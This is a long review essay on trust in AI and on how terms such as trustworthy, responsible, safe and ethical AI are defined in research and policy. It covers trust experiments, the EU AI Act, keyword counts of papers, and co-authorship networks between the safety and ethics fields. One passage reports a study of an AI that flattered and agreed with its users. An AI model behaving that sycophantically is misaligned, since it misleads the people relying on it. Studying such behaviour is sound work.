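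Ryan also has a practical worry. If a self-driving car crashes because of a fault in its decision-making, calling the car untrustworthy suggests that it failed in a duty that was actually the manufacturer's. This matters for responsible AI, which is supposed to identify who is accountable for such a crash.

The employer example is persuasive about how people use the word "trust", but it has less bearing on what anyone should require of an AI system. The tests for safety and robustness would be the same if the European guidelines had been called guidelines for reliable AI. Ryan's position that AI cannot be trusted also implies that all trust in it is misplaced, so a patient who trusts an accurate scanner makes the same mistake as one who trusts a broken scanner. To explain why the second patient is in more danger, Ryan would have to distinguish well-placed from badly placed reliance, which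 produces the same four combinations with "reliance" in place of "trust".

### Trust in a stated commitment

One reply to Ryan is to define trust in AI so that it does not require good will. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, do this using contracts, each of which is a particular thing the system is supposed to do. A person trusts a model with respect to a contract if she believes the model can fulfil it and accepts the risk that it may not. The model is trustworthy with respect to that contract if it can in fact fulfil it.

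They insist that the contract be explicit, and suggest that each of the European requirements could serve as one. Someone could therefore trust the bank's loan model to stay accurate when forms have missing fields, but not to treat women fairly. On this definition, "Do you trust AI?" is an incomplete question because it leaves out what the person is trusting the AI to do.

Even trust in a model's accuracy needs a contract that specifies which cases it covers. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that does no better than chance overall but is right more often about some groups than others. Suppose it is right about 90 of 100 salaried loan applicants and 10 of 100 self-employed ones. Its overall accuracy is 50%, but a loan officer who knows the pattern can safely follow it for salaried applicants. An explanation that revealed the pattern would give her good grounds for trusting the model on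 those applicants, without changing its predictions.

They call trust "warranted" if the model's trustworthiness causes it. If a user trusts a model because of its polished interface, the trust is unwarranted even when the model is good. This suggests testing for warranted trust by measuring people's trust before and after making the model actually better or worse. The more their trust changes, the more of it was warranted.

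Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran something close to this test in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers, and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The questions were so hard that people in a trial run got 47% of them right, about what guessing would give.

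When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time and the one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Making the assistant more accurate therefore raised reliance by 46 points with feedback but not at all without it. Jones and colleagues treat the two assistants as equally persuasive without feedback, so the inaccurate one's apparent advantage is probably noise.

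Unlike the proposed test, the experiment compared separate groups of people. These figures record whether participants took the advice, although a survey at the end also asked how much they trusted the assistant. Participants could hardly judge the answers for themselves, so people asking about their own trade would probably do better. But people often consult an AI because they don't know the answer, and someone who asks about a symptom or a tax rule may not find out for months whether the advice was right. In another of the experiments, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%, so the lack of good will that concerns Ryan did not deter them.

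### Explanations, references and labels

Users who get no feedback have to judge answers by other cues on the screen. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested several such cues on 4,927 people chosen to represent US adults. Participants rated how much they trusted real answers from Google's AI search to nine queries, on topics such as gun control and vaccines. They trusted the same text less when they believed AI had produced it. Adding reference links raised their trust in the AI answers, whether the links were valid, broken or invented. By the standard of Jacovi and colleagues, the extra trust was unwarranted, because making the references worse did not reduce it.

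Li and Aral also coloured parts of the text to show how confident the AI was, which lowered trust even when the colours signalled high confidence. A company that judged its designers by user trust would therefore have a reason to add links without checking them, and to remove the colouring.

Developers often offer explanations to earn trust. In a preregistered experiment, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people more likely to rely on an AI's answers, including its wrong ones. Inconsistencies in an explanation could reduce reliance on wrong answers.

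*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, found that people who trusted the AI more used its explanations more (*r* = 0.26) and the underlying evidence less (*r* = −0.29). These correlations are weak and do not establish whether the trust or the behaviour came first. One participant's account suggests that distrust came first: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". For that person, some distrust worked as a safety measure, which a programme to maximise trust would have removed.

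Labels can change what people say about a system without much changing what they do. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a preregistered study of 2,610 people and an AI that tended to flatter and agree with its users. Each participant saw either no label, a notice that they were dealing with AI, a warning that it was sycophantic, or a warning that also described the effects of sycophancy. The plain notice made no detectable difference. The sycophancy warning reduced what the researchers call moral trust by 0.18 standard deviations, which means roughly that the average person without a label trusted the AI more than 57% of those who saw the warning (50% would mean no effect). Trust in its performance fell by 0.11, less than the 0.15 the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect that would matter. The labels had only a limited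 effect on how far people followed the AI's advice. An official who surveyed users might conclude that the warnings had made them more careful, even though their behavior had changed little.

Favourable labels also have mixed effects on trust. The literature review in *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites one study in which seals on shopping websites raised trust and another in which AI certification labels had no effect. It also describes a proposed "tipping point", below which labels raise trust in a system and above which they add nothing. If that is right, certification would raise trust most in the least trustworthy systems.

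### Trust in institutions, and acceptable risk

The other reply to the category-mistake objection is that people who say they trust an AI system really trust the people or organization responsible for it. Ryan agrees that this is possible. A buyer on eBay relies on the site's algorithms but can trust the company, or the people who work there, to deal with fraud. This kind of trust requires evidence about the company that an outsider can judge, but the buyer doesn't have to understand the algorithms.

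O'Neill sees audit as one way to give people a basis for deciding whether to trust managers. A good audit also gives managers a reason to behave well, but an audit can do one without the other. For example, a hospital might improve its AI systems because of a 300-page technical audit that no patient could use. O'Neill observes that polls recorded falling trust during the decades in which British institutions became formally more accountable. This casts doubt on the idea that more checks automatically produce more trust, though it does not show that accountability caused the fall.

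The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt to make AI trustworthy through institutions of this kind. Laux and colleagues, who analysed the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act, argue that it conflates trustworthiness with acceptable risk. The proposal banned uses with "unacceptable" risks and required any remaining risks in high-risk systems to be "acceptable". Developers would often make that judgement themselves. The Commission had named lack of trust as a main reason for the slow uptake of AI, and hoped that people would trust systems that met the requirements.

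An AI system can meet a regulator's limit on errors and still give one group of people good reason not to trust it. In a hypothetical case, a welfare agency uses a model to look for fraud among 100,000 claimants, and the regulator allows it to wrongly accuse up to 1% of them. The model wrongly accuses 1,000 people, so the regulator correctly passes it. But 400 of those people live in one district with 5,000 claimants, so the rate is 8% there and about 0.6% everywhere else.

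The regulator could fix this by setting an error limit for each district. Suppose it does and the error rates become equal, but the agency falsely accused many of the same residents ten years earlier and never admitted it. The residents cannot inspect the model, so the agency's past conduct is some of the best evidence they have. Laux and colleagues cite the philosopher Scheman's idea of "rational distrust of the apparently trustworthy" for groups with this sort of history. A lower error limit would not resolve the residents' doubts, though an apology, compensation and a say in how the agency uses the model might begin to. The residents also cannot go elsewhere, as a bank's customers sometimes can.

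So Laux and colleagues are right that a system needs more than acceptable risk to be trustworthy. Acceptable risk is still necessary, because a system with unacceptable risks does not deserve trust, however well its owners have behaved.

*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* gives a more favourable reading, in which the Act's risk categories and certificates stand in for trustworthiness that users cannot check themselves. High-risk systems must carry the CE mark, which shows conformity with the Act, and human regulators oversee the process behind it. Someone who uses a marked system therefore relies on that oversight as well as on the machine. How much the mark adds depends on the assessors, and Laux and colleagues note that under the proposal outside assessors would charge fees and developers could apparently choose among them, which would give an assessor who wants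 repeat business a reason to be lenient.

The Act that the EU eventually adopted still aims to promote "trustworthy" AI but, as *Beyond trustworthy AI* points out, it sets no explicit goal for human trust. That seems sensible, because trust is easy to raise in the wrong way. In the research Laux and colleagues reviewed, people trusted automated public services more when told that a human was involved in the decision. Laux and colleagues warn that telling people this could raise trust even if the human had little or no effect on the outcome.

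## How researchers and policy documents use the words

The people who drafted the AI Act wanted "trustworthy" AI, and so do thousands of researchers, but they may not all want the same thing. Psychologists use the term "jingle fallacy" for assuming that two things are the same because they share a name, and "jangle fallacy" for assuming that two things differ because their names do. Edward Thorndike described the first in 1904, and Truman Kelley described the second in 1927.

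*Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* takes its examples from personality tests. One measure of "orderliness" uses the statement "I do unexpected things", and another uses "I can never find anything". Someone who does unexpected things may still find their belongings easily, so the same person could look orderly on one measure and disorderly on the other. "Grit" and "conscientiousness", by contrast, may be two names for much the same trait.

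Either mistake could harm an organisation. If "trustworthy AI" and "responsible AI" are two names for one job, a company with a team for each is paying twice. If "safety" covers several jobs, a company with a single safety team may think it has covered a danger that nobody there works on. *Beyond redundancy* notes that psychologists have worried more about duplicate names than about shared names that hide real differences, partly because standard statistical tests can find duplicates. A review that finds a lot of overlap between AI labels may also miss differences hidden by a shared name.

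### What CSET found in 2.3 million papers

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) suspected that policymakers and engineers were using the same terms to mean different things, and looked for examples (Probasco, Toney and Curlee, 2023). Their paper's title, *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI*, refers to a character in the film *The Princess Bride* who tells a companion that a word he keeps using doesn't mean what he thinks it means.

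They took their keywords from NIST's framework, dropping "valid" and "accurate" and adding "trust", for a total of 13. They dropped those two words because almost every AI paper aims at accuracy. A search for "accurate", for example, brought up models of house prices and wildfires. Of 2,324,124 AI papers published between 2010 and 2021, 322,209 (14%) had at least one of the 13 keywords in the title or abstract.

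Probasco and her co-authors read the titles and abstracts of the 50 most cited papers from 2021 for each keyword, 650 papers in all, to find out what researchers meant by the words.

| Keyword | Papers using it roughly as NIST does | What most of the others meant |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | More than half | Using AI to make something else reliable, such as a tunnel-boring machine |
| Safety | About half | Using AI to make other activities safer, such as construction or medicine |
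| Security | About a third at most | Using AI for cybersecurity, or a passing mention of something like food security |
| Bias | About a third, on racial or gender bias | A technical component of a model |

One paper in the "safety" group describes software that detects whether workers are wearing safety helmets. The software may well prevent injuries, but the paper isn't about making an AI system safe. An official who used the raw count to estimate how much research goes into safe AI could easily get double the true figure.

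"Bias" is even more misleading because it has technical meanings as well as a social one. An "inductive bias" is an assumption that lets a model generalise from its examples, and "weights and biases" are numbers that a model learns in training. Engineers include both on purpose. The study's summary says that researchers split evenly between the technical and the social meaning, but its detailed results put the technical meaning at nearly two-thirds.

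Probasco and colleagues point out that the 50 most cited papers are not a random sample, so these shares may not hold for all 322,209. They still show that the keywords do not reliably indicate a paper's subject.

Only 12% of the matching papers used more than one keyword. The most common pair, reliability and robustness, appeared in 4,500 papers, about 1.4% of the total. This could mean that researchers usually work on one property at a time, which would be evidence against the idea of one need. But abstracts are short, so researchers may have tested three properties and mentioned only one.

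Conference organisers group these terms together more readily than authors do. In 2023 the International Conference on Machine Learning listed accountability, fairness, privacy and robustness under "trustworthy machine learning", while NeurIPS, another leading conference, put safety, fairness and privacy under "social and economic aspects of machine learning". These headings help organisers sort submissions, and people who submit under the same one may have little else in common.

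A follow-up, CSET's *Who Cares About Trust*, looked at clusters of related research with many keyword papers, so it included relevant work that never uses the words. Reliability, safety and robustness were spread across many clusters, which suggests that researchers of all kinds use them as evaluation criteria, while privacy, security and explainability were concentrated in fewer, which suggests they are specialist subjects. If so, an organisation could reasonably expect all its engineers to test reliability but might need to hire a privacy specialist.

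### Newer counts

CSET's papers stop in 2021, before ChatGPT. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) covers 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Language models classified each paper's main subject as AI safety, AI ethics, reliability and explanation, or none of these. They used titles and abstracts because keywords were too ambiguous. For example, "alignment" can mean lining up two images. Safety rose from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when it overtook ethics by 1,282 papers to 1,213. Ethics stayed between 5% and 7% throughout.

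The result depends on a narrow definition of safety, which covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. Silva and Oduro counted the robustness of ordinary models as reliability, and usually counted social bias in language models as ethics. They acknowledge that this was a choice, and that Roytburg and Miller, who sorted papers with keyword lists and a language model, defined safety more broadly.

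How a study defines "AI safety" makes a large difference to what it finds. In the review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, the prominent themes were safe reinforcement learning (training by trial and error without dangerous errors), attacks on models, and adapting models to new kinds of data. In Silva and Oduro's count, 72% of safety papers were about interpretability, red-teaming or training models to behave as intended. The two studies cover different years, but they also define the term differently, so a paper on a medical scanner that works with blurry images could count as safety research in one and not in the other.

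Even under a definition built around severe dangers, only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva and Oduro's study (1.3%) were mainly about control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. That share probably understates interest in catastrophic risks, because many people study interpretability out of worry about loss of control, and conference proceedings leave out online forums and company reports.

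Silva and Oduro argue that safety research ignores harm to Black people. They acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definition, which assigns most work on bias to ethics. They therefore also checked the vocabulary of 254 papers that focused on race, regardless of category. Only 3 described racial harm in the language of safety. Several of the others found that measures meant to make models safer, such as filters for toxic language, harm speakers of African American English, but still described this as an ethical problem. Someone who builds such a filter and searches for "safety" research on it might never find these papers.

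Different names can also cover the same papers. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI*, gathered 17,799 articles on responsible AI by searching titles and keywords for terms such as fairness, safety and privacy. Nine of those terms are also among CSET's 13 keywords for trustworthy AI. A paper on privacy could therefore count as responsible AI in one study and as trustworthy AI in the other, even if it never used either phrase. Zhang and colleagues found 380 articles that used the term "responsible AI".

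Researchers who use one of the labels often disagree about it or leave it undefined. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, found the word "trustworthiness" in 241 articles from two AI ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT, but judged that only 43 contributed something to the subject. They sorted the 43 into seven ways of understanding the word, including openness about how a system works, auditing, the human qualities people see in a machine, and technical reliability. Transparency came up in 21 of the articles and safety in 3. FAccT's full name includes "transparency", so its authors were likely to favour it, but the emphasis in these articles is still noticeably different from that of NIST's list. The review also criticises the field for confusing people's trust with the qualities that would justify it. *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models*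 (2025) looked at 68 papers and found that only 18 defined trust or trustworthiness, even counting implied definitions.

### Five countries and six principles

Governments have more reason than academics to define their terms, because other people have to follow their documents. *Trust Issues* (Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco, 2024) compared ten policy documents from Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six terms appeared in documents from all five countries: accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency.

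Japan's principles and Canada's guidance use "fairness" in rather different senses. Japan's principles rule out unjustified discrimination and list grounds such as gender, race and religion. Canada's guidance does not discuss discrimination under this heading and relies on procedural fairness, an established legal idea that entitles an applicant to an impartial decision-maker, a decision without undue delay, a chance to respond, and reasons for the decision.

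Suppose a benefits agency uses a model that approves 70% of eligible applicants from one ethnic group and 50% of equally eligible applicants from another. The agency answers everyone promptly, gives reasons, and lets a neutral official hear each complaint. It would fail the Japanese version of fairness but might pass the Canadian one, though it could still face serious consequences under Canadian human rights law. An auditor using the Canadian document would ask for complaint files and response times, while one using the Japanese document would ask for approval rates by group.

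Countries also differ on explainability. British guidance says that people should be able to discuss a decision with a competent human being. Japan's says only that organisations should explain decisions case by case. Canada expects less explanation when a system's effects are brief and reversible. On accountability, Canada makes the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme responsible for a government system. Most of the other countries set out no such process.

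Toney-Wails and colleagues at CSET concluded that these differences "do not represent substantial disagreements" and that governments could overcome them. In an earlier post, from around the time of the UK's 2023 AI summit, CSET said the variation was large enough to affect technology sharing and whether systems work across borders. Both can be right. No government rejects another's principles, but a company selling one system in all five countries has to meet five sets of expectations. In Britain, for example, it may need trained staff who can explain a decision to a customer, a need that better engineering will not meet. The company's position is more relevant than the governments' to whether one team could do all the work.

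Policymakers and researchers also give the terms very different amounts of attention. Accountability was among the most frequent terms in the policy documents but the rarest of CSET's keywords in research. In 2021 it appeared in 276 papers, compared with 14,812 for reliability. Most of the highly cited papers on accountability discussed the concept or its importance rather than proposing a way to achieve it. This is a particular problem for responsible AI, which centers on having someone answer for a system's effects.

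### How much the definitions overlap

Reviews that collect definitions should show whether the labels are interchangeable. Reyes-Cruz and colleagues searched four databases for reviews published between 2013 and May 2024 that mentioned AI together with "responsible" or "responsibility". After removing duplicates, they screened 555 papers and kept 12, excluding some because their methods were too vague to repeat. Five of the 12 reviews gave no definition.

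Five out of 12 is less damning than it sounds because the search was broad. The 12 include reviews about dentistry, chatbots for engineering students and playful ways to teach AI to children, and two of them never explicitly mention responsible AI. A review of teaching games has little reason to define the term.

Reviews that relate responsible AI to other labels do so in incompatible ways. Some treat it as a synonym for ethical or trustworthy AI, some as one item on a list beside them, and some as a broader category that includes all the others. One review expanded its search for "responsible" to include "ethics", "trust" and "trustworthy" as variations of the same word. This is a sensible way to avoid missing papers, but pooling the terms at the start means the review cannot show whether they differ.

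Göllner, Tropmann-Frick and Brumen (2024), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, measured the overlap between the terms used to define responsible, trustworthy, ethical and human-centred AI. They analysed 254 papers from 2020 and 2021, only 5 of which explicitly set out what "responsible" AI involves. Eight terms were common to all four concepts: explainability, safety, fairness, accountability, ethics, security, privacy and transparency. They report this as an overlap of 24%, which implies about 33 terms altogether.

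The 24% figure is weakly supported. The circle for responsible AI is based on those 5 papers and the circle for human-centred AI on a single source, so the overlap could not be larger than that source's list. The search accepted only papers containing a word that begins with "privacy", so privacy was very likely to appear everywhere. The selection is also hard to retrace, because the exclusions given in the text would leave 3,720 papers, not 254.

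The percentage also depends on how finely the terms are divided. Göllner and colleagues later merge the eight shared terms into four (ethics, security, privacy and explainability) because they consider fairness, for example, part of ethics. If the other 25 or so terms stayed separate, the overlap would fall from 24% to about 14%, even though no definition had changed. Merging the unshared terms too could raise it far above 24%.

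Göllner and colleagues conclude that trustworthiness is one requirement of responsible AI, while NIST lists accountability as one characteristic of trustworthy AI. Either term can therefore include the other, depending on the definition, and the qualities listed under each could overlap heavily in both cases.

### Why shared headings are not shared requirements

The best-known evidence of agreement comes from counts of ethical principles. In 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena analysed 84 documents containing principles or guidelines for AI and found that they converged on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility, and privacy. Agreement on these headings does not necessarily mean agreement on what the world wants from AI.

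But Reyes-Cruz and colleagues also report that the documents rarely defined responsibility. In most documents that used the word, it meant acting with integrity or working out who was legally and morally liable. In a smaller number, it meant dealing with the underlying causes of harm. A company could accept liability for every accident, do nothing about the causes, and still have something to report under "responsibility".

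A heading such as "fairness" names a topic, but a requirement also has to specify who must do what, for whom, and how anyone would tell whether they had done it. A count of principles would record two lenders as favouring fairness even if their promises differed. Suppose one promises to approve the same share of men and women among those who would repay, and the other promises to approve the same share of all the men and women who apply. If 800 of 1,000 male applicants and 600 of 1,000 female applicants would repay, a model that approves exactly those people keeps the first promise but breaks the second, because it approves 80% of men and 60% of women. To keep the second promise, the lender would have to refuse 200 men who would repay, lend to 200 women who would not, or do some of each.

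Umbrella terms are even less specific. Stix (2022) observes that the labels in AI policy refer to "varying objectives and measures" but have in common the hope of AI that benefits society. Zhang and colleagues quote a warning that high-level principles can "hide deep political and normative disagreement".

*The epistemologies of trust* (2026), which grew out of discussions among institute leaders at George Washington University, goes further. It attributes the lack of an agreed definition of trustworthy AI to different worldviews rather than a technical gap. If that is right, more careful drafting would help the two lenders see that they disagree, but it would not settle which promise either should make.

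### From words to work

These studies show fairly clearly that authors use "responsible AI", "trustworthy AI" and "ethical AI" interchangeably, often without defining them, and that single words such as "safety" and "fairness" cover several different things. They provide much less evidence about whether the work described by these terms overlaps. An abstract that mentions robustness may report a year of testing or offer only a sentence of reassurance, and counting mentions does not distinguish between them. Counts also don't show whether the people who tested for robustness could have done the fairness analysis, or whether either piece of work changed a system that anyone uses.

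Publications are also a poor sample of what organisations do. A bank that checks its loan model every month may never write a paper about it. CSET searched only in English, so it missed nearly all the papers in the Chinese database it used, where 98.5% are in Chinese.

Psychologists have a better method for finding misleading labels. *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement* compares how similar two scales' names are with how similar their questions are. Similar names with different questions indicate a jingle, and different names with similar questions indicate a jangle. Applying this method to the AI labels would require comparing the tasks that teams carry out and the evidence they produce, but titles and abstracts contain very little of either.

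## How far safety and ethics researchers work apart

Co-authorship also helps show whether the work overlaps, because co-authors have usually shared some of the tasks behind a paper. The studies below compare AI safety with AI ethics and do not treat trustworthy AI or responsible AI as separate communities.

### How the two communities formed

The AI safety community developed largely outside universities. *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) traces it to the early 2000s and to people interested in existential risk, effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and longtermism (the view that the far future matters greatly in decisions now). In the typical career it describes, a computer science student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, argues about it on web forums, takes a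 job building language models, and reads the safety papers posted on those forums.

They think the community keeps itself going in four ways: forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. The Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed, also helped by making grants to many of the community's organisations and projects in 2022. The fund closed after his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt, but the community carried on.

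*Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) reported that AI safety had no conference of its own, though it ran regular workshops at the big machine-learning conferences and had attracted philanthropists worried about existential risk. Some safety researchers now train in fellowship programmes whose mentors come from universities and companies. One of these programmes, MATS, has produced about 185 papers, according to a commenter on *What Holds AI Safety Together*, a study of co-authorship in the field.

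AI ethics developed more within academia. Silva and Oduro trace it to studies of systems already in use, such as face-analysis software whose errors varied by race and gender, and a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care. Its two main conferences, AIES and FAccT, both began in 2018.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, draws on Ahmed and colleagues' work to describe a close-knit group that relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks becoming a monoculture. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a similar complaint, that safety researchers escaped academia's problems but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. Both may be right, but Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine the ethics community in depth, and it might look just as close-knit if someone studied it for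 as long.

### Counting collaborations

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the gap between the two fields. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. In a trial, the keywords matched many unrelated papers, so they had a language model check whether each match was mainly about AI safety or AI ethics. That left 6,442 papers.

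Each paper's score was the number of safety keywords it matched divided by the total number of keywords it matched. A paper scoring 1 was classed as purely safety, one scoring 0 as purely ethics, and anything in between as mixed. The keyword lists build in answers to some disputed questions. "Trustworthy AI" and "responsible AI" are both ethics keywords, for example, while "explainability" is a safety keyword, so a paper on explaining loan refusals to applicants could count as safety research.

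A network of five researchers illustrates the measurement. Ana, Ben and Cara work on safety, and Dan and Ella work on ethics. Each pair of safety researchers has written a paper together, and so have Cara and Dan, and Dan and Ella, which gives the network five ties.

*Homophily* is the share of ties that join two people from the same group. Here it is four out of five, or 80%. Among ties that involve a safety researcher it is three out of four (75%), and among ties that involve an ethics researcher it is one out of two (50%). The overall figure is higher than either because the tie between Cara and Dan, which joins the two groups, is included in both groups' figures but counted only once in the total.

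*Bridging* is how many of the shortest routes between the groups run through a few well-connected people. Of the six possible pairs of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, four are connected only through Cara. *Path length* is the number of ties on the shortest route between two people. Ana is two ties from Dan and three from Ella.

In the real network, which leaves out authors with only one paper, overall homophily was 83.1%, with 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. If people chose co-authors at random and the groups were about the same size, the overall figure would be around 50%, so at first sight the two fields look very separate.

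### What happens to the people in the middle

Cara shows why that figure needs care. Suppose her paper with Dan is about fairness. She now has papers on both sides, which makes her a mixed author, like 2,328 of the 4,564 real authors with two or more papers (51%). How divided the little network looks depends on what happens to her:

- If she drops out, only the Ana–Ben and Dan–Ella ties remain, and homophily is 100%.
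- If she counts as a safety researcher because most of her papers are about safety, it is 80%.
- If she stays in a group of her own, only two of the five ties join people from the same group, and it is 40%.

Roytburg and Miller do not explain which of these they did, but their numbers narrow the possibilities. For every 100 ties between the groups, the rates of 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics imply about 277 ties within safety and 214 within ethics. Ties within groups therefore make up 491 of 591, or 83.1%, which matches the published figure, so the calculation included only two groups.

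They can't simply have dropped the mixed authors either, because the headline figure would then have been 100%. Under their definitions, a purely safety author and a purely ethics author can never have written a paper together, since that paper would have to be both purely safety and purely ethics. They most likely put each mixed author on whichever side was nearer. If so, the headline figure counts half of the authors, including the people most likely to connect the two fields, as members of one side or the other.

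Someone with nine safety papers and one that also mentions privacy would count as "mixed", so the 51% doesn't mean that half of these researchers really work in both fields. The 83.1% doesn't mean that hardly anyone does, either.

The evidence is also somewhat circular, because the same papers are used to link authors and to label them as safety or ethics researchers. Suppose two people write one safety paper together and two more papers each without the other, and a coin toss decides whether each of those other papers is about safety or ethics. Each author then has a three-in-four chance of having mostly safety papers, so the chance that their labels match is (3/4)² + (1/4)² = 62.5%, even though neither prefers to work with people in their own field. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels at random among the authors, which removes this effect from the baseline but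 not from the real figure.

Papers with many authors add to the problem. A paper with two authors creates one tie and a paper with 20 creates 190, nearly all of them probably within one group. *What Holds AI Safety Together* gives each tie less weight the more authors a paper has, which seems sensible. These problems probably don't explain the whole gap between 50% and 83.1%. Safety and ethics researchers probably do prefer to work with their own side, but less strongly than the 83.1% figure suggests.

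### Bridges and distances

The evidence that the link between the fields depends on a few people is weaker. Roytburg and Miller ranked authors by how many collaborators they had and compared the real network with two random versions. One shuffled the labels on the same network, and the other gave authors new collaborators but kept the number each had.

| Share of safety–ethics routes that run through | Real network | Shuffled labels | New collaborators |
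|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Top 5%, after removing the 200 best-connected authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

One percent of authors carry 58% of the routes, mostly because research networks have hubs, whatever the subject. When the labels "safety" and "ethics" are assigned at random to the same people, 1% of authors still carry 53%. *What Holds AI Safety Together* found something similar within AI safety. Fewer than 10% of the authors it studied had more than one affiliation, but they made up over 60% of the quarter who were most often on the shortest routes between others.

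Roytburg and Miller also describe the connection between the fields as extremely fragile, because removing 100 authors cuts the share carried by the top 1% to zero, but it falls to zero in both random networks too. The last row of the table shows that the top 5% hold up slightly better in the real network than in either random one.

Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5% expected by chance. The figure is 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers and 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers, so an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be within five steps of a safety researcher than of another ethics researcher. Within seven steps, the difference between cross-group pairs and the average within-group pair is one percentage point, which is not statistically significant.

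The 21.5% is also odd because it is higher than the average within the two groups (19.3%). Shuffling labels only among the purely safety and purely ethics authors should give about 18.6%, the average over all their pairs. The shuffling probably gave some of those labels to mixed authors, who tend to have more papers and therefore more paths to everyone else. If so, the part of the gap related to safety and ethics is closer to two percentage points than five.

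The distance also depends on who counts as a safety researcher. Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 of these papers with their own data. Using a narrower definition of safety, they agreed with 81.1% of the study's ethics labels but only 27.3% of its safety labels. Most of the other papers labelled as safety were about ordinary reliability or general machine learning. The study therefore mostly measures how far ethics researchers are from people who work on robustness. The forum-based community that Ahmed and colleagues describe could well be further from ethics researchers.

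### Do they read each other?

Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that people can learn from each other without writing papers together. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) looked for signs of such learning in the text of the papers. They took 1,775 papers from AIES and FAccT. Safety still had no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they collected 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review and from 35 labs and individual researchers. A language model then gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how seriously it engaged with the other field and one for how far it combined the two.

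Of the papers studied, 95.4% were classed as "disengaged". Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mentioned the other field. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 set the two fields' concerns side by side, 59 tried to bridge them and 32 attacked the other field. Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to attack the other field.

This supports the idea of a split, but the 95.4% figure overstates it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, yet a paper could be labelled disengaged just for keeping to its subject. A fairness paper that used a safety technique purely as a tool would also be labelled disengaged, although that is the sort of overlap an employer would care about. Most papers on heart disease presumably don't discuss the priorities of cancer research either, so without the same count for two other neighbouring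 fields, it's hard to know whether 95% is unusual.

About 31% of the rare bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning and 25% with training models on human preferences, compared with roughly 10% each among the disengaged papers. None of the bridging papers dealt with robustness against attacks, which featured in 20% of the disengaged papers. Researchers who cross over mostly do so to discuss whose values a system should follow, and do their engineering work within their own field.

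Their methods differ too. In Silva and Oduro's data, 37.6% of safety papers examined the inside of a model, compared with 2.2% of ethics papers. About 10% of ethics papers included a study of people and 5% an audit, compared with 1.1% and 0.4% of safety papers. This is some of the better evidence for separate agendas, because a team that can do one kind of study may not know how to do the other. But the difference is only one of emphasis, since most papers in both fields relied on automated measurements (68.5% in ethics and 93.8% in safety).

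*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), based on a survey of 93 researchers and interviews with 17, suggests less separation. Seventy-seven of the 93 said they worked in more than one of four areas: technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative. Respondents from different areas mostly agreed about how serious four risks were, including biased decisions and human extinction. But technical researchers collaborated across disciplines least, and valued research with human participants less than sociotechnical researchers did.

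Bo and colleagues found most of their survey respondents through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which exists to bring the two fields together, so people who dislike the other side were unlikely to be there. The survey does show that the split is not universal, and that people who agree about the risks may still disagree about what counts as evidence.

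### Benchmarks, venues and methods

Roytburg and Miller think the fields should merge into one discipline. One of their three proposals is a set of shared benchmarks. A test might require a model both to resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round its safeguards) and to treat different groups fairly.

Such a test would be most useful for catching fixes that cause other problems, like the toxic-language filters that harm speakers of African American English. A safety team that measured only toxicity would have counted these filters as a success.

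But someone has to decide how to combine the two results. Suppose model A resists 95% of jailbreaks and has a 20-point gap in accuracy between two groups of users, while model B resists 80% and has a 2-point gap. Averaging the scores would hide each model's weakness, and setting a minimum for each test would require someone to choose the minimums. If two specialists each ran their usual test and only reported the results together, the benchmark would be joint only in name. The benchmark would also favour what a computer can score and leave out much of what ethics researchers learn from audits and from talking to people.

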